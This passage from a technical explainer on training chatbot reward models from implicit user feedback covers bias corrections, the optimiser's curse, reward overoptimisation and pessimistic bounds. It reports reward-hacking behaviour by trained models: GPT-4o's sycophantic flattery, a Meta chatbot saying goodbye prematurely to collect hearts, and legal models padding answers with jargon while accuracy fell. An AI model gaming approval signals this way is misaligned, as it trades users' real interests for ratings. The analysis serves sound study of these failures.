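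The paper's only full example has a similar weakness. A user asks how to hide malicious software and requests a second answer from "John", a character with no restrictions. The policy trained without correction refuses, then writes an answer as John that also advises against the idea and contains no instructions. Wang and colleagues nevertheless classify John's answer as harmful assistance. ImplicitRM's policy refuses both as itself and as John.

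ImplicitRM's comparison also omits two closely related methods, CausalRM and RecRec. ImplicitRM adapted its likelihood bound from RecRec, so comparing the two would help show whether anything else in ImplicitRM improves the results.

### 1.2 billion search sessions

None of these experiments used real user behaviour. The best evidence from real users comes from search engines, where researchers have corrected click data for bias for years. Most academic tests also used simulated clicks until Zou and colleagues released a dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu in 2022. It contains over 1.2 billion search sessions with clicks, and experts' relevance ratings for 397,572 pairs of queries and documents. Researchers can train a model on the clicks and test it on the experts' ratings.

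Zou and colleagues compared four correction methods with a model that treated clicks as honest ratings. Overall, none of the four did significantly better. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, re-examined this result and found serious flaws in the original experiments:

- A random ordering of the documents scored higher than every model.
- The inverse propensity weights came from a software library, not from Baidu's own data.
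- About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box of related searches or a page with no title.
- All but one of the methods scored each document separately, although losses that compare documents often work better.

Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, trained new language models to represent the text, and tuned each method over several learning rates. They first checked whether there was a bias to correct. Some documents had appeared at several positions for the same query, so comparing their click rates could show how much position matters. Three versions of this comparison and a fourth method, which used similar documents instead of identical ones, gave similar estimates. All four showed that users were much more likely to look at results near the top.

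A copy log doesn't allow this kind of comparison between chat and factual answers. The researchers do warn that Baidu's algorithm probably didn't move the documents at random, so something else may have changed along with the position.

The corrections assume the same product as in the copy log, but replace the disposition to copy with the chance that a user examines a position. One of them, RegressionEM, also uses soft labels as ImplicitRM does, but its propensity depends only on the position and not on the text. The Baidu data are therefore close to a real-world test of ImplicitRM's loss, with a propensity that is easier to learn.

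### Better predictions of clicks, but not of relevance

The table gives results with the new text features, averaged over five runs. The ranking score is the discounted cumulative gain of the top ten results, which sums the experts' ratings with less weight on lower positions. The click error is the average negative log-probability of what users did, so lower is better.

| Loss | Correction | Ranking score | Click error |
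|---|---|---|---|
| Each document separately | None | 7.546 | 0.221 |
| | Two-tower | 7.639 | 0.213 |
| | RegressionEM | 7.657 | 0.215 |
| | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.436 | 0.214 |
| Whole page together | None | 7.844 | |
| | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.885 | |
| | DLA | 7.890 | |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.233 | |
| | PairD | 8.216 | |

Two-tower models add a document score to a position score and convert the sum into a click probability. DLA learns relevance and position effects together, using each to correct the other. Unbiased LambdaMART uses PairD.

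Every correction in the first group predicted clicks better than the uncorrected model, but inverse propensity weighting made the ranking significantly worse. RegressionEM had the largest gain of any correction, 0.11, but its scores varied by about as much between runs. Changing the loss from the first type to LambdaRank, with no correction, gained 0.69. Results with two other sets of features were similar, though some corrections gave small gains with one set and none with another.

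When Hager and colleagues used the corrections to train whole language models from scratch, the effects were larger but not consistently good. They trained each of the six models on 512 million documents.

| Loss | Correction | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Each document separately | None | 7.251 |
| | Two-tower | 7.456 |
| | Inverse propensity weighting | 6.296 |
| Whole page together | None | 8.478 |
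| | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.450 |
| | DLA | 7.802 |

Weighting lowered the ranking score by about 1 with either loss, and in one case the score fell below the 6.69 of a random ordering. The best model had no correction. Weighting lowered the scores even though the researchers had clipped examination probabilities at 0.1 as a safeguard. The exact differences are uncertain because each method was tested with only one model, but the results don't support treating a theoretically unbiased loss as a safe default.

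Competitions on the same data provide only limited evidence that corrections help. In the click-data category of the 2023 WSDM Cup, two of the top three teams used corrections, and the winners reported gains from correcting for features such as a result's height and media type as well as its position. But the teams were trying to win and didn't compare their systems with uncorrected ones. In a later competition, NTCIR's ULTRE-2, the organisers found that DLA beat an uncorrected model that scored documents separately but was only marginally better than an uncorrected one that compared whole pages, so most of the apparent benefit of the correction came from the loss function.

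### Why the corrections may have failed

The corrections may have failed to recover relevance, but Hager and colleagues also found reasons to doubt the test. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, got a ranking score of 9.544, higher than any model trained on clicks. When they added BM25's score to the inputs of models trained on clicks, the best result was 7.810. Training on clicks led the models to ignore BM25's score, even though ranking by that score does very well when measured against the experts' ratings.

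One possible reason is that users and experts judge pages differently. A user may be in the middle of a longer search or want a page that lets them do something, while an expert sees only the query and the document. A perfect correction could make a model better for users without improving its ranking score on the expert ratings. If so, those ratings are a poor measure of what the corrections are meant to estimate.

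The training and test data also differ. Users saw only the top ten results, but the experts rated documents from the top thousand, many of them much less relevant. Only 12.7% of the test queries appear in the data used for the main comparison. Baidu's ranking was already strong, so a model may do well by imitating it without separating relevance from position.

Lack of identification is a less likely explanation for position effects, because four methods produced similar estimates. More complex user behaviour is a plausible explanation, but Hager and colleagues point out that simple corrections have still helped in simulations where user behaviour was more complex than the corrections assumed. They stress that their results apply only to this dataset, not to the field as a whole.

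The study shows that a model can predict behaviour better without being much better at identifying relevant documents. The corrected models had learned a real position effect, which made their click predictions more accurate, but they were hardly better at finding documents that experts considered relevant.

### What a fair test would need

For a chatbot, the test labels should come from the users whose behaviour is in the log. The developer could ask a random sample of these users which of two responses to their own prompt they prefer, and keep the answers out of training. The sample must include people who rarely copy anything, and the developer would have to make an effort to get their answers. Using paid annotators instead would bring back the problem with Baidu's experts.

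Such a test need not be expensive. Suppose two reward models disagree about 20% of response pairs, and the better one is right about 60% of those, so their overall accuracy differs by 4 percentage points. About 200 labels on the disputed pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With randomly chosen pairs, it would take about 1,000 labels to cover 200 disputed pairs.

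The test should measure how well a model ranks responses to the same prompt, because that is what algorithms like GRPO use. The accuracy of the scores themselves is worth reporting separately. Every method needs the same features, the same amount of tuning and several training runs. Three further reference points would make the results much easier to interpret:

- an uncorrected model, with its scores rescaled to match the overall liking rate
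- a model trained on complete labels, where these exist, to show the best achievable result
- a model trained only on as many explicit labels as the developer could buy for the cost of the correction

The last of these matters to a developer deciding whether to use a sophisticated correction. If a few thousand labels from users produce a better reward model than a million copies with the correction, the correction is not worth using.

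Simulations would still be useful because they can show how a method fails when the truth is known. But the propensity has to vary among liked responses, for example because users seldom copy the chat replies they like. A harder test would add a second simulated world with an identical copy log, in which users like few chat replies but readily copy those. If the true liking rates for chat replies are 0.80 and 0.08, a method that uses only the log must give them the same average score in both worlds, so that score will be off by at least 0.36 in one of them. The researcher could then add a small number of randomised feedback requests to each world and measure how many the method needs to tell the worlds apart.

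A test of the resulting policies should include ordinary requests as well as harmful ones, and compare each policy with the model it started from. It should also collect new user judgements of the trained policies' responses, because the old log contains only responses from earlier versions of the chatbot.

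## Why can an unbiased reward still mislead the policy trained on it?

Training a policy means searching for responses with high estimated rewards. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the search favours responses whose estimates happen to be too high.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose all responses to a prompt have the same true reward, and each estimate is that reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with an average of zero. A developer picks the response with the highest estimate.

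| Responses compared | Average overestimate for the winner, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one that looks best. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for an unbiased estimate of it. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Since $V_{i^*}$ is at least as high as $V_j$,

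$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}]\ge\mathbb{E}[V_j]=\mu_j\ge\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The chosen option is therefore, on average, no better than its estimate and usually worse. This is the earlier result that the lowest estimated loss tends to be too low, with the sign reversed.

Real differences between the options reduce the problem, but slowly. With three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to an error in their simulation.

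Their remedy is Bayesian, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls it "rather straightforward". The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values, updates it with the estimates, and ranks the options by their posterior means. If the true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise has standard deviation $s$, the posterior mean is

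$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(V_i-m).$$

Replacing each estimate with its posterior mean pulls every estimate towards the average, and pulls noisy ones further. This removes the expected disappointment because the posterior mean is the expected true value given all the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates. But the prior has to be right. If the noise and the true values both have a standard deviation of 1, the analyst should halve each estimate's distance from the average. An analyst who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 3 will reduce that distance by only a tenth.

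### When some estimates are noisier than others

Suppose 200 responses have the same true reward, and the noise in their estimated rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1 for half of them and 1.0 for the rest. The highest estimate in the precise group will be about 0.25 too high and the highest in the noisy group about 2.5 too high, so the highest estimate overall will nearly always come from the noisy group. Even if the true reward of every response in the precise group were 2 higher, the highest estimate would still come from the noisy group about 70% of the time.

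In a log of thumbs ratings, the noisy group is the responses users rarely rate. With inverse propensity weighting, the variance of an estimate is roughly proportional to one over the propensity. If users rate one kind of response a hundredth as often as another, the standard deviation of its estimated reward is about ten times as large, as in the example. The search therefore draws the policy towards the kinds of response that have the least feedback.

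The true rewards will normally differ too. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| Ranking by | Winner from the noisy group | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 92% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Posterior mean | 8% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The posterior means still lead to better choices, even though they are biased for any particular response, understating the good ones and overstating the bad ones.

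Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, studied the optimiser's curse in recommenders that learn from skewed logs. They used Bayesian estimates of uncertainty to make the reward model's predictions more pessimistic, which improved recommendations in a wide range of simulations. The benefit was clearest when the system that produced the logs had randomised little, there was little training data and there were many items to choose from. A chatbot is an extreme case of the last condition because it can write an enormous number of responses.

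The calculations above treat each response's error as independent, whereas a neural reward model makes similar errors on similar responses. This leaves fewer separate chances for an overestimate, but when the model overestimates one response, it usually overestimates many similar ones that the policy can find.

### How the policy leaves the training data

Selection can happen without any change to the policy. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes how often the model writes each kind of response. For the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best policy is

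$$\pi(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponential can turn a rare response into the usual one. In the earlier log, one response in a thousand flatters the user, users dislike the flattery, and the reward model scores it at 0.95. Suppose the score and true reward of every other response are both 0.5.

| $\beta$ | Flattering responses | Average score | Average true reward |
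|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 0.90 | 0.06 |

At $\beta=0.05$, a mistake that barely affects the training loss determines most of what the policy writes.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a mundane example of such a mistake, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If the training data contain few bad responses with apologies, they can't correct this pattern, and a policy rewarded for apologising will produce many such responses.

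### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

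The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. In the formula for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back where it started at $d=a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

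Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, investigated how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

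$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on $K$ restricts how selective the policy can be. The limit on $M$ exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. About $2pM$ of those responses suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of $n$ normal variables grows like $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so if $p$ is 1%, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations. Increasing the KL budget beyond $\log(1+2pM)$, which is 8.7 in the larger case, can't raise the ceiling further.

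They tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve was not measurably better than one based on $\log M$, which explained 99.0%, but it fit significantly better for larger proxies. They optimised by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reweighting sampled responses, so the experiment didn't include policy training.

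Aouad and colleagues prove that a method can come close to the ceiling by using a proxy equal to the posterior mean, which is also Smith and Winkler's remedy. With this proxy, a policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward, so further optimisation may stop helping but can't make the policy worse on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured means their trained reward models lacked this property in the regions the policies reached.

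The same pattern appears with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with scores from a cheap language model that graded each response against written criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model also graded the policy's responses on separate test questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

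Randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step reduced the decline on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. This works against tricks that satisfy one particular criterion, but most of the decline remained.

The decline can also begin very early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model missed 141 that it had previously answered correctly and corrected 4 that it had previously missed. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar decline with a hand-built reward that gave points for searching, citations and formatting. The reward reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

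None of these rewards had an unbiasedness theorem for user feedback, but such a theorem wouldn't have ruled out any of these failures, because it doesn't cover the new responses a policy writes.

### Why more optimisation can reduce the true reward

The optimiser's curse explains disappointment, but in its simplest form it doesn't explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward $R$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$ with mean zero, and $R$ is also normally distributed, with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that responses with a proxy score of $u$ then have an average true reward of

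$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,u.$$

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half as much as the score. It never falls as the score rises, so a downturn in true reward would require a different kind of error.

One possible cause is extrapolation: if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think such failures cause most of the decline in their experiments.

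Errors can also be larger for some levels of true reward than for others, even though they average zero at every level. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The estimates are exact for very good and very bad responses, with true rewards above 1 or below −1. For responses in between, the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the policy produces only responses with estimates above some threshold.

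| Threshold for the estimate | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

At a threshold of 1, many of the selected responses are truly good. Nearly all of those selected at a threshold of 4 are middling responses with large errors, because hardly any response has a true reward above 4. As the threshold rises without limit, the average true reward of the selected responses eventually turns up again and approaches 1, because large errors push the best of the middling responses over the threshold most easily. Kwa and colleagues state incorrectly that this average returns to zero. The average never exceeds 1, however hard the policy optimises, whereas with exact estimates it would grow indefinitely.

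This could easily happen with user feedback. If people readily rate excellent and terrible responses but ignore adequate ones, the estimates will be noisiest for the adequate responses, which will then get many of the highest scores.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The main result of Kwa and colleagues concerns errors that are occasionally very large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c>0$, and *light-tailed* if that probability shrinks at least as fast as one of these exponentials. A heavy-tailed error can still be unbiased, for example if it is symmetric around zero.

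Suppose that under the starting policy, the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light tail). A new policy behaves the same way, except that it gives responses with errors above $t$ a total probability of $1/t$. These responses add at least $t\times1/t=1$ to the average reward. The penalty for this change is the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy.

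| $t$ | How often the policy exploits the error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty tends to zero as the errors become more extreme. Putting probability $c/t$ instead of $1/t$ on responses with errors of at least $t$ adds about $c$ or more to the average estimated reward, and the penalty still tends to zero as $t$ grows. So for any $\beta$, some policies have an arbitrarily high estimated reward and almost no KL penalty. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are hardly better than the starting one, because nearly all their responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

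With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small increase in the average error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then reducing $\beta$ towards zero raises the true reward without limit. They acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and suggest that this may explain why Gao and colleagues saw a decline.

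To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. Scores for ordinary text looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence (the unit when logarithms are natural) and raised average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring for those two models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad policies with high rewards exist, and training may not find them.

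A reward model that outputs the probability of a like, as ImplicitRM's does, can't have heavy-tailed errors because its scores lie between 0 and 1. That prevents this failure but not the one in the flattery example, where the scores were also bounded.

### When approval is the wrong target

The problems so far come from errors in estimating whether users like a response. A policy can also go wrong when those estimates are perfect, because a response that users like may not be good for them.

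Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. Among such users, 80% would like a response that praises the plan and 60% would like one that explains the flaw, but the praise would help only 10% of them and the explanation would help 70%. A perfect model of approval scores the responses at 0.8 and 0.6, so the policy learns to praise the plan. Better propensities or a larger log wouldn't change this, because 0.8 and 0.6 are the true approval rates. Experiments with gold reward models don't cover this problem, as Gao and colleagues note, because they treat the gold score as the truth.

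The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and also mentions memory of past conversations as a factor in some cases. This assessment was early, and OpenAI didn't publish measurements of how much each change contributed.

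Before release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Those users were rating the new model's own responses, so their approval wasn't just extrapolated from an old log. A more accurate estimate of approval therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

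In a Meta experiment published the following month, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on the reward model that predicts heart reactions. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
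| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so it is also an estimate. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user hadn't finished. Both optimised versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

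The reward model correctly predicted that these changes would bring more hearts. But users may send a heart after a goodbye because they liked the whole conversation, in which case saying goodbye sooner doesn't make the conversation better.

A developer can partly distinguish estimation errors from a wrong target by asking users to rate the trained policy's responses. If the reward model predicts that 90% of users will like them and only 55% do, its estimates are wrong. If 90% do like them, the estimates are fine, but the responses may still be bad for users. Checking this requires other evidence, such as whether the advice worked or whether users still approve of it a month later. Such evidence is scarcer than immediate ratings and harder to connect to a single response. Han and colleagues also found that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to model.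 A reward based on them may have a better target but noisier estimates, which makes the optimiser's curse worse.

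## Which guarantees protect the policy?

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so a policy depends mainly on the differences between their scores. An unbiased reward model can rank responses wrongly more often than a biased one. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. A biased model that halves every reward scores them at 0.30 and 0.25. Its mean squared error is 0.076, but it always ranks the two correctly. A second model is unbiased, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each score. Its mean squared error is lower, at 0.04, but it ranks the responses wrongly 36% of the time, because the noise in the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.28 and the true gap is only 0.1.

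### Errors that leave the policy unchanged

Under the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Adding a constant $b(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies these terms by $\exp(b(x)/\beta)$, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. A reward model could overrate every answer about tax law by 0.3 and still lead to the same policy as a model without that error.

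Multiplying all rewards by a positive number $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. If the starting model writes the two responses equally often and $\beta=0.1$, a policy trained on the true rewards writes the better one 73% of the time. With the halved rewards, this falls to 62%, and halving $\beta$ as well brings it back to 73%.

This makes some errors in a copy log less serious than they look. Suppose the propensity depends only on the prompt, because people seldom copy anything from a casual chat. The copy rate is then $p(x)\,r(x,y)$, which ranks the responses to each prompt correctly even uncorrected. At a propensity of 0.05, the gaps between scores are a twentieth of their proper size, so the KL penalty is effectively 20 times as strong for that prompt. The policy learns too little from chat, but in the right direction. A propensity that differs between responses to the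 same prompt does more harm, because it can reverse their order.

### From average error to regret

To bound a policy's regret, write $J(\pi)$ for its average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average estimated reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy available and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimated reward. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

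The middle bracket is zero or negative because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The other two are the reward model's average errors on the responses that each policy writes. The developer can relate these to the error on the training data by reweighting. If $e=\hat r-r$ is the error on a response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that wrote the data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e\right]\right|\le\sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon,\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

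where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error on the training responses. The *coverage coefficient* $C(\pi)$ is 1 if the policy writes exactly what the data contain, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in the data. Putting the pieces together,

$$\text{regret}\le\varepsilon\left(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\right).$$

An accurate loss estimate helps only with $\varepsilon$, because the coverage coefficients don't depend on the loss. When the reward model outputs the probability of a like, its expected ideal loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at least $2\varepsilon^2$, so an ideal loss near that minimum implies a small $\varepsilon$.

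In the earlier log, one response in a thousand flatters the user and has a true reward of 0 but a score of 0.95, while every other response has a score and a true reward of 0.5. Here $\varepsilon$ is only $0.95\times\sqrt{0.001}=0.03$. A policy that never flatters has a coverage coefficient of about 1, so its estimated reward can be off by at most 0.03. A policy that always flatters has a coefficient of 1,000, so its estimated reward can be off by as much as $0.03\times31.6=0.95$, which is its actual error.

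The coefficient of the best policy is often tolerable, because it is small whenever the log contains plenty of good responses. The coefficient of the learned policy is more dangerous, because the optimiser's curse tends to make that policy favour overestimated responses, which are often rare in the data. A developer who wants a guarantee before training must therefore assume that the data cover every policy the optimiser might choose, as DRPO's theorem about its selected policy does.

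### How pessimism removes the dangerous term

*Pessimism* means optimising a lower estimate of the reward that falls where the data are thin. In the simplest version, the developer chooses the policy that maximises $\hat J(\pi)-\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. Since the estimate for any policy is off by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$,

$$\begin{aligned}J(\hat\pi)&\ge\hat J(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\\&\ge\hat J(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\\&\ge J(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}.\end{aligned}$$

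The second step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised estimate. The regret is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$, which doesn't depend on how well the data cover the learned policy. The same argument works with any other policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, so $\hat\pi$ is worse than $\pi$ by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. This bound is smaller the better the data cover $\pi$.

In the flattery example, the penalised estimate is $0.95-0.95=0$ for the policy that always flatters and $0.50-0.03=0.47$ for the policy that never does. The policy with the highest penalised estimate flatters in 1.8% of its responses. Its regret is 0.009, well within the bound of 0.06.

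No method can improve much on the pessimistic bound in the worst case. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how to choose a response using a fixed, imperfect reward model. They prove that for any algorithm and any sufficiently large coverage coefficient $C^*$ that some policy attains, there is a true reward and a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ such that the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon$. The pessimistic bound is within a factor of eight of this lower bound. To get a better guarantee, a developer has to reduce the reward model's error, improve the coverage or know more about the errors than their average size.

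### When maximum likelihood fails

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a small example in which the standard method fails however much data the developer collects. The example has four responses and two features. The reward of a response is the sum of the weights of its features, and the true weights are −1 and 0.1.

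| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if B happens to beat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | −0.9 | $w+0.1$ |
| B | first only | −1.0 | $w$ |
| C | neither | 0 | 0 |
| D | second only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, so B beats C with probability $1/(1+e)\approx 0.27$ even though B's reward is lower by 1. If B wins, the only evidence about the first feature is in its favour. Maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, then gives this feature a positive weight $w$. As a result, the *greedy* policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, picks A, whose reward is 1 lower than that of the best choice, D. The expected regret is therefore about 0.27 for large $n$, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is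 at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

Meanwhile, the reward model appears to improve as $n$ grows, because the wrong weight affects only one comparison in $n$ and its contribution to the average squared error on the training data shrinks like $1/n$. A chat log can have the same weakness if it contains millions of ratings but only one for some kind of response.

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic version builds a confidence set of all the weights reasonably compatible with the data, then scores each policy by the weights in that set that are worst for it. A and B both depend on the first feature's weight, which could easily be negative, so their worst-case estimates are low. D depends only on the second feature, which has $n-1$ comparisons behind it. The regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

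Their guarantee assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features. For nonlinear rewards, they can bound the estimation error only up to a term that doesn't vanish with more data. The confidence set also relies on the Bradley–Terry model of how people make choices. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids assuming such a model. It uses linear constraints to find a set of rewards that agree with the comparisons, and gives an example in which maximum likelihood fails and its method finds the best policy.

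### Learning scores or learning gaps

Since only gaps matter, a developer could train the reward model on gaps directly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compares two ways of using the same numerical ratings. The *pointwise* method minimises the squared difference between each score and its rating. The *pairwise* method takes two responses to the same prompt and minimises the squared difference between the gap in their scores and the gap in their ratings.

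Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are friendly and half are frustrated. Users in friendly conversations rate every answer 0.4 higher. In both kinds, a long answer is 0.1 worse than a short one, but the chatbot writes long answers 90% of the time in friendly conversations and 10% in frustrated ones.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly conversation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Frustrated conversation | 0.4 | 0.3 |
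| Average over the log | 0.44 | 0.66 |

A pointwise reward model that uses only the length of the answer will learn the scores in the bottom row and lead to long answers on every prompt, each with a regret of 0.1. Better propensities can't fix this, because the ideal loss itself is lowest for these scores. The pairwise method compares long and short answers within the same conversation and learns the correct gap of −0.1.

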